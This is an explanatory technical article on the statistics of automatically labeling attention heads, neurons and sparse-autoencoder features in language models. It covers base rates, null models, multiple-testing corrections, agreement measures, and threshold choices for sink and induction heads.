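# Base rates and null models for automated labeling of neural network components

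## Labels, thresholds, base rates and null models

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain neural networks by describing what their internal parts do. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: breaking a network into parts, proposing a function for each part, and testing whether the proposal is right. Large networks have too many parts to inspect by hand, so much of the second step is now automated. A program computes a number for every part, compares it with a cut-off and attaches a label such as "induction head" or "dog neuron". The label's usefulness depends on how common the named function is among the parts and how often the program attaches the label to parts without that function.

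### Components and detectors

A component is any part of a network that can be labeled. In language models, the usual components are attention heads, neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights that sum to one to that token and the earlier ones, and copies in information from them in proportion to the weights. Researchers say a head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of open models for research. Two of them, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, have 32 layers of 32 heads, so each model has 1,024 heads.

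A neuron is a smaller unit that outputs a single number, its activation. Early work tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note the same problem in attention heads.

Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to get around it. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. Its first half turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Its second half multiplies each nonzero number by a fixed direction and adds the results to rebuild the original activations. One entry in the list, together with its direction, is a feature. The autoencoders that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2* have between 16,000 and 1 million features for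 a single layer.

A detector is a procedure that scores a component and assigns it a label if the score passes a threshold. One such label is "induction head", for an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a text contains "the red fox" and later "the red", an induction head at the second "red" attends to "fox", which helps the model predict "fox" again. A detector can average the attention weight that each head places on the token after the earlier occurrence, over many texts, and label every head whose average exceeds, say, 0.3.

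Labeling a head requires choosing both a score and a threshold. The induction score in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures attention to the earlier "red" rather than to "fox". Switching to the more usual position changes the assigned role of 13.1% of heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses a relative threshold, which requires a head to put at least 30 times as much attention on the target as an even spread over the text would. The attention required therefore depends on the length of the text. With one target among 101 tokens, an even spread gives the target 1%, so the head needs 30%. With 1,001 tokens, it needs only 3%. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) uses an absolute threshold for attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first, that receive much of a head's attention whatever the text. It calls a head a "sink head" only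 if the head puts more than 90% of its attention on the first token at positions where the text gives no basis for a prediction. A head that puts 40% of its attention on the first of 101 tokens could pass the relative threshold but fail the absolute one.

*Attention Head Labels*, a set of online notes, separates pattern labels, which describe where a head attends, from mechanism labels, which describe what the head does. A head can fit a pattern label without fitting the associated mechanism label. For example, two heads can attend to the same name while one raises the probability of that name in the output and the other lowers it. Attention weights alone cannot distinguish these heads. To verify a mechanism label, researchers have to examine what the head writes into the model and ablate the head, which means removing or replacing its output to see how the model's behavior changes.

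### How often a label is right

Suppose that a network has N components and that a share b of them, the base rate, have some property. The detector labels a share s of the components that have it (the sensitivity) and a share f of those that lack it (the false positive rate). It then hands out N × b × s correct labels and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

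precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

This example uses 1,000 heads, about as many as in the Pythia models above, and a detector with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

| Genuine heads among 1,000 | Correct labels | False labels | Precision | Precision if every head got the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% | 20% |
| 700 | 630 | 15 | 98% | 70% |

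With 20 genuine heads, the detector finds 18 of them but also labels 5% of the other 980, so only 18 of its 67 labels are right. With 700 genuine heads and the same error rates, 630 of its 645 labels are right, but most of that success comes from the higher base rate. Labeling every head without computing anything would be right 70% of the time. Compared with labeling every head, the detector improves precision by a factor of 1.4 when 700 heads are genuine and by a factor of 13 when 20 are. With fewer than about 53 genuine heads, most of its labels are wrong.

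Overall accuracy does not show the problem. When 20 of 1,000 heads are genuine, a program that never assigns a label classifies 980 heads correctly, while the detector classifies only 949 correctly.

This arithmetic is familiar from medical screening. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through a test for mild cognitive impairment, which affects about 1% of the population. The test detects 80% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, it finds 80 of the 100 cases and raises 495 false alarms, so about 86% of the positive results are wrong.

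The base rate of a concept among the test inputs also matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical neuron that is active on pictures of pets and is tested on six pictures of animals, three of which show a dog or a cat. A common way to grade a description is to count how many of the pictures that activate the neuron most fit it. By that measure, "animal" gets the same perfect score as "pet", because every picture in the set shows an animal. The grader can see that "animal" is too broad only by also checking the pictures that don't activate the neuron.

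### When most components receive the same label

Some detectors give one label to a large part of the network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, between 35% and 63% of all heads use the first token as a sink. *ICA Lens* (2026) splits a model's activations into directions using independent component analysis, a classical statistical method. It found a usable label for 142 of 150 randomly drawn components, so the label share (the share of components that get a label, rightly or wrongly) was 95% for labels of any kind.

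A high label share has at least three possible explanations, each needing a different check. One is that the property really is common, in which case a second method, such as ablating a random sample of the labeled components, should confirm most of the labels. Those labels would be correct but not very informative, because a label shared by 63% of heads does little to tell one head from another.

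The threshold may be too low. A researcher can check this by recomputing the share of components that receive the label over a range of thresholds. If the share falls from 60% to 20% after a small increase in the threshold, most of the labeled components scored just above the original threshold, and the 60% depended as much on the choice of threshold as on the network.

The score may also be high in any network, trained or not. Attention to the first token is an example, because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/2 at the second position, 1/3 at the third, and so on. Even without any training, the average weight is 0.29 over a text of ten tokens and about 0.05 over 100 tokens. A detector that used short texts and a threshold of 0.25 would label this head a sink.

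How much rides on the last possibility follows from the quantities already defined. The label share is s × b + f × (1 − b), and solving for the base rate gives

b = (label share − f) / (s − f)

If 645 of 1,000 heads are labeled, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the estimated number of heads that have the function is 700. If the false positive rate is 0.5 instead, the estimate falls to about 363, and precision drops from 98% to 51%. The false positive rate can't be determined from the labels alone, so it has to be estimated separately, usually with a null model.

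### Null models and what each holds fixed

A null model is a version of the network, the data or the labels with the structure being tested removed. Running the detector on it gives the scores that arise without that structure. If a component's real score is higher than nearly all of these, chance and the structure left in the null model are poor explanations for it. The usual summary is the p-value, which is the probability, under the null model, of a score at least as high as the observed one.

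There are several families, which differ in what they destroy and what they leave in place.

| Null model | What changes | What stays fixed | Question it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | All learned weights | Architecture, input text, detector | Does the score depend on training at all? |
| Partly random weights | The weights of some layers, or of all layers above the token embeddings | The remaining learned weights | Which trained part does the score depend on? |
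| Shuffled labels | Which category goes with which input, or which score with which component | The network, its activations, the size of each category | Do scores and categories match better than random pairs would? |
| Altered inputs | The text or images, for instance their order or their repetitions | The trained network | Does the score depend on the pattern in the input that the label names? |
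| Matched random components | The choice of components | The network and inputs, and the layer, number or size of the chosen components | Do the labeled components differ from comparable ones? |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues for routine tests of this kind and adds two variants. One is a partly trained checkpoint, a copy of the network saved early in training. The other is a random rotation of the activations, which preserves all distances and angles between them but mixes the individual axes. After rotation, a result tied to particular neurons should disappear, while a result about overall geometry should remain. The paper also recommends that researchers report which null they chose, because a result can pass a test against one null but not another.

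*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares small language models with recorded human brain responses, using random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null". This reference shows whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer, and the fitted step that links activations to brain data. It cannot show that any particular training content made the difference, so the study also compares models trained on simple stories with models trained on computer code, using the same training and evaluation procedure for both. Similarly, if a head labeled "induction" scores higher than a random network, training explains the difference, but only a test with altered inputs would reveal whether the head might score just as high on text without any repetition.

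*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) uses a shuffling test in its study of 192 attention heads in Google's Gemma 4 31B. Ablation had singled out four heads as important, and all four were among the 38 heads with the highest score for copying text. To estimate how likely this was by chance, the researchers kept the four heads fixed and shuffled the copying scores across all 192 heads 10,000 times. The probability of all four landing in the top 38 was 0.0013. It rose to 0.0133, which is still low, after they allowed for an analyst trying three different scores and three different cut-offs and keeping the best combination. The probability also depends on the cut-off. With the top 31 heads, all four still qualify and the probability is 0.0006. With the top 30, one drops out and it is 0.012, and with the top 15, only one remains and it is 0.28.

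This shuffle holds the set of scores fixed but ignores depth. Three of the four heads are in the same layer, so if copying scores tend to be high in that layer, the layer alone could explain part of the match. *Attention Head Labels* recommends a within-layer null for such cases, which compares heads only with others at the same depth.

Matched random components work on the same principle, except that the researcher draws new components instead of shuffling scores. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) compares each ablation of a labeled set with ablations of ten random sets of the same size. The random sets come from the whole pool of components, so they match the labeled set in size but not in layer. Ten sets are enough for a usable average but too few for a formal test at the 5% level, because the smallest p-value they can give is 1/11, or about 0.09, under the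 Monte Carlo formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

### Testing many components at once

Even with a perfect null model, a detector run on thousands of components can produce many false positives. A p-value below 0.05 is unusual for any one component that lacks the function, but about 50 out of 1,000 such components will have one by chance.

The best-known demonstration comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis then tested each voxel (a small cube of the scanned volume) for a difference between the photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside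 the brain cavity. About eight would be expected to pass by chance alone. Because neighboring voxels share noise and the analysis also smooths the image, false positives tend to form clusters that look like a brain region. When the team applied either of two standard corrections, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

A strict-looking threshold therefore did not protect against chance findings. In the journal version of the study, Bennett, Baird and colleagues point out that researchers used the same cut-offs for 15,000 voxels as for 45,000, although three times as many tests produce three times as many chance findings. They also found that 193 of 260 papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 applied a correction.

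The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. It controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* puts that probability at 40% for ten uncorrected tests at the 0.05 level (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 1,000 heads, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.00005. This threshold lets through few false labels, but it also excludes many genuine heads.

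*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a different target, the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false findings among all findings reported. The share counts as zero when there are no findings. A researcher who wants a list of candidate heads for further study may accept that 5% of the list is wrong rather than try to avoid every error.

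In an example with six heads, made-up p-values and a target FDR of 5%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure first sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It then gives each one its own limit, equal to its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
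| 3 | 0.028 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.640 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 |

The procedure starts with the largest p-value and moves up the ranking until it finds one within its limit. The sixth and fifth p-values exceed their limits (the fifth is 0.045 against 0.0417), but the fourth is within its limit (0.031 against 0.0333). The procedure therefore accepts labels for the top four heads, including the third, whose p-value exceeds its own limit. Bonferroni would accept one label, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would accept five.

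The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the share of false findings by keeping a cautious estimate of that share within a target. At a threshold t, chance produces at most about t × m false findings among m tests, and dividing this by the number of findings gives the estimate. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that their procedure picks the threshold with the most findings for which the estimate stays within the target. In the head-labeling example with 20 genuine heads, a threshold of 0.05 gave 67 labels, so the estimate is 0.05 × 1,000 / 67, or 75%, close to the actual share of 73%. With 700 genuine heads, the estimate is 0.05 × 1,000 / 645, or 7.8%, while the actual share is 2.3%. The procedure is too cautious when a property is common because it treats all 1,000 heads as possible sources of false positives, although only 300 of them are.

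The term "false discovery rate" can cause confusion. Colquhoun's screening example uses it for the share of wrong results from a single kind of test at a known base rate. In a later reply, *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, Colquhoun (2015) conceded that the term may have been a mistake, since corrections for multiple comparisons change nothing when there is only one test.

According to *Bon-EV*, a paper on multiple testing in genetics, the guarantee holds when tests are independent or positively correlated. It is uncertain whether autoencoder features meet this condition, because two features can substitute for each other, so that one is active when the other is not. The multiple-testing problem is also larger for these features than for heads. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) considers 32,000 features, for which an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would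 produce 1,600 chance findings if none were real. It uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features, as controls.

A statistical correction can't fix a label that is wrong for reasons other than chance. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave the small language model GPT-2 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The model failed on 61 of them. The researchers tested 24,576 autoencoder features for a difference between failures and successes, and 146 passed the Holm correction, a stepwise and somewhat less strict form of Bonferroni. The strongest already had a machine-written label about cryptographic keys, but it was responding to the words "the keys" in sentences that had nothing to do with cryptography. Those words appeared in 45 sentences, and the model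 failed on 42 of them. The association was far too strong to be chance, but when the researchers removed the feature's contribution, accuracy on those 45 sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature was not causing the failures.

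## Attention heads when most receive the same label

Programs that sort attention heads by where they attend usually produce one large class and several small ones. The large class tends to consist of sinks, which are heads that attend mainly to the first token. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* sorts all 1,088 heads of five Pythia models this way, using a rule simple enough to work through by hand.

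### How the Pythia rule works

The five models have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each one reads sequences of unrelated tokens in which a string such as "A B C D" appears once and later starts again with "A B C", so that the correct next token is "D". At the last position, the program records four numbers for every head and averages them over many sequences:

- the attention on the token just before;
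- the attention on the first token;
- the attention on the earlier copy of the current token;
- the entropy of the attention weights, which is 0 bits if one token gets everything and 3 bits if eight tokens get equal shares.

The thresholds for the first three numbers are 0.20 for "previous token", 0.30 for "sink" and 0.15 for "induction". The last position can attend to 22 tokens, so spreading its attention evenly would give each token 0.045. All three thresholds are at least three times that.

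The program divides each number by its threshold. A head gets the label with the largest result if the number passes its threshold and the result is at least 1.5 times the second largest. If no label leads by that margin, a head with an entropy of 3 bits or more becomes "diffuse". A head with lower entropy gets its highest-scoring label if it passes the threshold, and otherwise it also becomes "diffuse".

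Suppose a head puts 0.40 of its attention on the first token and 0.25 on the previous one, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 20 tokens. Dividing the first two scores by their thresholds gives 1.33 and 1.25, which are too close to settle the label. The head's entropy is 3.07 bits, so it is labeled "diffuse" even though two tokens get 65% of its attention. If the remaining 0.35 went to a single unrelated token, the entropy would be about 1.6 bits and the head would be labeled a "sink".

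| Model | Heads | Sink | Diffuse | Previous token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 35.4% | 35.4% | 22.9% | 6.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 13.9% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 62.8% | 28.9% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 56.2% | 32.0% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 67.2% | 26.6% | 4.4% | 1.8% |

Sinks make up 35% to 67% of heads, depending on the model, and about 62% of all 1,088. The paper's text gives the upper end as 63%, but its breakdown by model reaches 67.2%. A program that labeled every head in Pythia-1.4B a sink would match this classification for two out of three heads.

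The researchers also halved and doubled the thresholds, which changed between 7% and 35% of the labels. In the worst case, then, about a third of the heads had a label that depended on the choice of threshold. They scaled all three thresholds together, which left the 1.5-fold comparison between labels unchanged, so this tested only part of the rule.

Conclusions about groups of heads were more robust. The study extracts circuits, which are small sets of connections that are enough to perform the copying task, and finds that sink heads are rare in the core that the circuits share. This result was significant in all 25 combinations of model and threshold. Previous-token heads are unusually common in the same core, a result that had the same direction in all 25 combinations and was significant in 20. In the other five, extreme thresholds left too few labeled heads for a useful test. Wrong labels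 mostly shrink the measured difference between groups, so a group comparison can still hold when many labels are wrong, whereas a claim about a single head depends on that head's label being correct.

The "induction" label measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token rather than to the token after that copy, which is the answer, so no change of threshold would fix it. The percentages in the table correspond to only 27 of these duplicate-token heads. When the researchers applied the same threshold of 0.15 to attention on the answer, 100 heads passed. The weights of those 100 heads also support the label, because they match the output of earlier previous-token heads better than the weights of other heads in the same layers do. An induction head needs that output to find its target.

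### Labels from the shape of the attention matrix

Other programs label a head by the shape of its attention matrix, which has a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it can attend to. In *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, Ermakov (2026) compares each matrix with nine shapes, including bands along the diagonal, square blocks and an arrowhead. An arrowhead consists of one column, the matching row and the diagonal. It fits a head in which most tokens attend either to one shared token or to themselves, so it is the natural shape for a sink.

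Ermakov scored the 1,264 heads of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20 passages of text. With passages of 512 tokens, the arrowhead was the best fit for 69%, 67% and 80% of head-passage pairs respectively, and blocks were the best fit for most of the rest. In all three models, the first three or four layers mostly got block labels and later layers mostly got arrowheads.

The nine shapes cover very different numbers of cells, so the share of attention that falls inside each one is not a fair comparison. At 512 tokens an arrowhead covers about 0.6% of the matrix, while a pair of blocks covers 50% and would catch about half of the attention by luck. The density-normalized score corrects for this:

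score = (share of squared attention outside the shape) / (1 − ρ)^(3/2)

Here ρ is the share of cells that the shape covers, and the head is labeled with the lowest-scoring shape. Suppose that 80% of a head's squared attention falls inside the two blocks and 50% inside the arrowhead. The blocks score 0.20 / 0.354 = 0.57 and the arrowhead scores 0.50 / 0.991 = 0.50, so the head is labeled an arrowhead. An exponent of 1 would correct only for the squared attention expected to fall inside the shape under a random arrangement. The blocks would then score 0.40 and the arrowhead 0.50, so the label would be blocks. Ermakov chose the larger exponent to penalize dense shapes further, which favors arrowheads.

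Squaring the attention weights also favors heads that concentrate attention on the first token. If every token puts 0.40 of its attention on the first token and spreads the other 0.60 evenly over 100 tokens, the first token accounts for 98% of the squared attention. The head looks like a nearly perfect arrowhead although most of its attention goes elsewhere.

Before scoring a shape, the program searches for the token order that fits it best, with the original order among the candidates. The search changed only 3.5% of the labels in GPT-2 and 6.5% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but it changed 23% in Qwen2.5-7B, where it raised the arrowhead share from 61% to 80%. Nearly all of the changes in Qwen2.5-7B came from five passages that began with "The". In those passages the sink was not the first token, so fewer than 2% of heads counted as arrowheads in the original order. A detector that checked only the first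 token would have missed these sinks.

The null model in this study is a random reordering of the tokens. The winning shape typically scored 7% to 12% of its average over five random orders, so the fit is far better than an arbitrary order would give. But this compares the best order found by a search with the average of orders chosen without one. In Ermakov's experiments on artificial matrices, reported elsewhere in the paper, even a random shape with the right number of cells recovered part of the signal, because a free search can pack large entries into almost any set of cells.

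A random order also destroys structure that every language model has before training. Because attention runs only backward, even a head that spreads its attention evenly has an orderly matrix. At 512 tokens, two blocks in the original order would cover 93% of such a head's squared attention, and the resulting score would be about a fifth of the random-order level. Beating the null by a wide margin is therefore weak evidence that a block label reflects something learned. The evidence is stronger for the arrowhead label, because an arrowhead would cover only 34% of the same head's squared attention. Backward-only attention therefore does not explain why so many heads fit an arrowhead.

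### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

One way to check a label is to see whether the same head gets it again on different text. Ermakov found each head's most common label and counted how many of the 20 passages produced it. In GPT-2 at 512 tokens, the average was 91%. Across the three models, agreement was 96% to 99% for heads whose most common label was arrowhead and only 64% to 74% for the others, so the high average depends on most heads being arrowheads.

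The comparison between passages of 128 and 512 tokens has the same weakness. At both lengths, 91% to 95% of heads had the same most common label, but this fell to 70% to 77% after excluding heads that were arrowheads at both lengths. Scoring 128 tokens picked at random from the 512 takes less compute, but it matched the full-length label in only about 40% of cases, because removing tokens breaks up the bands and blocks.

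Raw agreement is misleading whenever one label dominates. Suppose two programs each label 80% of heads "arrowhead", independently of each other. They will both assign "arrowhead" to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the heads. If there is only one other label, they will also agree on that label for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68% of heads in total, even if neither program uses any information about the network.

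Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, subtracts what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the chance agreement, one multiplies the two programs' shares for each label and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. In this example, the two programs label 1,000 heads:

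| | Second program: arrowhead | Second program: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program: arrowhead | 725 | 75 | 800 |
| First program: other | 75 | 125 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The two programs agree on 850 heads, or 85%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53, so they achieve about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The table also shows that the second program confirms 91% of the first program's arrowheads but only 63% of its other labels.

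The same rate of agreement gives a lower kappa when most heads have the same label. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 77% to 87% of heads keep the same label when the researchers draw new test sequences. Given Pythia-70M's label shares, chance agreement is 31%, so 77% agreement would give a kappa of 0.67. In Pythia-1.4B, where two-thirds of heads are sinks, chance agreement is 52%, so 77% agreement would give a kappa of 0.52.

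Percent agreement is most misleading when a label is rare. The duplicate-token criterion selects 27 induction heads and the answer-position criterion selects 100. Even if all 27 were among the 100, the two criteria would disagree on 73 heads. They would still agree on 93% of the 1,088 heads, nearly all of which neither criterion selects, but kappa would be only 0.40.

Predictions of labels need a similar correction. Ermakov predicted a head's shape from four simple statistics, including its entropy and average largest weight. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions were right 89% of the time, compared with 80% for always answering "arrowhead". Using the four statistics therefore avoided a little under half of the constant answer's errors.

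### Scores with and without a gap

The choice of threshold matters less when few components score near it. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, describes such a case in BLOOM, a family of open language models. Schallon measured each head's average attention on the first token in four BLOOM models and called a head collapsed if that average exceeded 0.50. Between 31% and 44% of heads were collapsed, depending on the model. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which has 384 heads, most scores were either near 0 or above 0.8. Schallon concludes that a threshold of 0.40 or 0.60 would give nearly the same labels.

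A threshold works best on a two-peaked distribution like this one, because the cut-off falls where the data already separate. But some of BLOOM's heads fall in the gap between the peaks. For a later experiment, Schallon lists scores for heads with index 5 in layers 5 to 22. All 18 of them score between 0.166 and 0.666, inside the gap, and they make up almost 5% of the model's heads. Four of the 18 count as collapsed, with scores of 0.507, 0.517, 0.535 and 0.666. With a threshold of 0.60, only one would.

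Two peaks can also come partly from the architecture. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers a head's raw attention scores in proportion to distance, at a fixed rate that differs between heads. In a layer with 16 heads, the rate falls from 0.71 per token for the first head to 0.0039 for the last. For a token 100 positions back, this lowers the raw score by 71 in the first head and 0.4 in the last. Because the model exponentiates these scores, the first head gives almost no attention to a first token that far back, while the last head's weight on it falls by only about a third. Some heads therefore score near 0 for reasons that have little to do with what they learned.

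The collapsed heads are concentrated at the high indices, where Schallon's formula gives the weakest penalties. Schallon nevertheless attributes the collapse to the steepest penalties. A fair comparison would match each collapsed head with heads that have the same penalty.

Schallon also reset the collapsed heads to random weights and retrained them, on the theory that they were broken. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 16.99 to 15.13 on the training material but rose from 21.45 to 27.52 on a separate set of prompts. When the experiment included the 18 heads with index 5, 14 of which counted as healthy, training perplexity fell further, to 13.90 after one pass through the data. Retraining seems to lower perplexity on the training material whether or not a head is labeled "collapsed", so the improvement does not confirm that the label identifies broken heads.

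Many scores have no gap between high-scoring and low-scoring heads. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, measured how steeply each head's attention falls from its most attended token to its least, and tested whether heads in image and audio models form two groups. The test did not find two groups in either type of model. The centers of the two best-fitting groups were 0.66 standard deviations apart for images and 1.23 for audio. The distance was 7.1 on artificial data with two real groups, so the test could detect a gap. A threshold on a score like this has to fall where many heads score, so every small adjustment to it will change the share of heads that receive the label.

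Yang and Li also show that whether a head receives a label can depend on how the label is defined. "Sparse attention" can mean that a head has only a few unusually large weights, or that a small share of tokens receives most of its attention. If a head's raw attention scores are random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the number of unusually large weights grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so the head is sparse by the first definition. It isn't sparse by the second, because covering 90% of its attention takes about 61% of the tokens.

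One experiment used the second definition, counting a head as sparse if 10% or fewer of the tokens covered 90% of its attention. Two small models, with 3.2 and 4.3 million parameters, were trained from scratch on text split into bytes. By the end of training, 93% of heads in one model and 75% in the other were sparse. As a control, the same architectures were trained on random bytes, which contain no patterns to learn. Some heads still became sparse, but fewer than with text.

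A network trained on random bytes goes through the whole training procedure, unlike a network with random weights, but has no language to learn from. The difference in label share between this control and a model trained on real text is the part of the share that depends on real text. The control also has sparse heads, so training can produce the pattern without real text. In a related run, Yang and Li trained a model on books and found that the median share of tokens needed for 90% coverage fell from 67% to 30%, while next-token accuracy rose to 41%. The share also fell on shuffled text, but accuracy stayed near 5%. A rise in sparsity alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything useful.

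### Whether a sink head is inactive

Researchers often treat sink heads as idle. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, the lists of numbers it can copy from each token. The first token's value vector is often close to zero, so a head that attends only to that token adds almost nothing to the model. But that vector may not be small, and a head that attends to many tokens can also produce a tiny output if all their value vectors are small.

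Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested the assumption with 12 ways of scoring inactivity. Six are basic scores:

- average attention on the first token;
- average entropy of the attention weights;
- size of the first token's value vector;
- average size of all value vectors;
- size of the head's output at the last token;
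- average size of the head's output.

The other six divide each of these by the average for the same layer, since typical sizes vary widely with depth.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers set every threshold to select about 10% of heads, then compared the selections. The most similar pair had an overlap of 0.58, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. No score had a precision above 0.19 when judged against first-token attention, except the layer-adjusted version of first-token attention itself. Two random sets of 10% would give a precision of 0.10 and an overlap of about 0.05. So the heads that the other scores pick as inactive are at most about twice as likely as random heads to be among the strongest sinks.

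Thresholds of this kind fix the share of labeled heads in advance. This allows a fair comparison between scores, but the 10% does not estimate how many heads are inactive. To estimate that, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran an ablation experiment on 14 models answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They selected heads separately for each input and set their outputs to zero. As a control, they also zeroed the same number of heads picked uniformly at random, without matching their layers.

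Scores were compared by the share of heads that could be removed using each one while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. That share averaged 4.61% for first-token attention and 12.18% for the best of the other scores. The gap was much larger in the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2 7B, at 1.46% against 19.54%. The most reliable score was the average size of a head's output relative to its layer, which ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13.

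The 12.18% figure somewhat overstates how well the alternatives do, because it uses whichever of the 11 other scores did best for each model. But the conclusion still holds with a single score. On three models for which the paper gives separate results, using relative output size removed an average of 8.60% of heads, compared with 2.64% for first-token attention. First-token attention did slightly better than every alternative in three of the 14 models.

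The failure comes partly from sinks at positions other than the first token. OLMo-2 7B has two sink tokens, and the sink in Qwen2.5-7B tends to be the second token. A first-token detector misses heads that rely on these sinks, much as it would on the passages beginning with "The" in the arrowhead study.

The threshold needed to select a given share of heads also depends on the input text. To select 15% of heads in the OLMo-2 model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a first-token threshold of 0.077 for MMLU, 0.109 for WinoGrande (a test of pronouns) and 0.265 for PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning). MMLU prompts include five worked examples and run to about 3,000 tokens, while PIQA prompts include no examples. Different heads were selected too. On MMLU they were concentrated in late layers and included more than 60% of the heads in layer 23, and on PIQA they included more than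 half of the heads in layer 3. For relative output size, the three thresholds were between 0.435 and 0.473, and the selected heads were spread across the layers similarly on all three tests.

Ablation results also depend on the task. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, selecting heads by first-token attention allowed only 1% of them to be removed on MMLU but 31% on PIQA, where it beat every other score. Across all models, the best alternative scores allowed 21% of heads to be removed on PIQA and 14% on WinoGrande. A head can be inactive on one input and necessary on another, so the share of heads labeled "inactive" means little unless the kind of text is specified.

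## Induction heads and the score expected by chance

The standard test for an induction head gives the model a block of random tokens, repeated once, and records where each head attends during the second copy. Grammar and common word pairs don't help predict random tokens, so the model can predict the second copy only by looking back at the first.

### The prefix-matching score

With the block "A B C D", the model reads "A B C D A B C D". The target at the second "A" is the first "B", the target at the second "B" is the first "C", and so on. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention on these targets. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, define it as follows for a block of R tokens:

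score = (1/R) × the sum of a(i, i − R + 1) over positions i = R + 1 to 2R

Here a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. A head that always puts all its attention on the target scores 1.

A head that spreads its attention evenly, regardless of the text, scores more than 0. At position i it can attend to i tokens, so the target gets a weight of 1/i. When the block length R is large, the average weight over the second copy is about (ln 2)/R, or 0.69/R.

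| Tokens in the block | Tokens in the whole text | Score from uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.292 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.159 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.083 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.0007 |

TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, uses blocks of 50 tokens by default, while *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses blocks of 1,000, so their chance levels differ by a factor of 20. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the null value of the score as zero, but uniform attention on its 101-token texts would produce a score of about 0.014. Treating chance as zero hardly matters for a head that scores 0.5, but it would matter a great deal in a text of eight tokens.

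### Random attention and untrained heads

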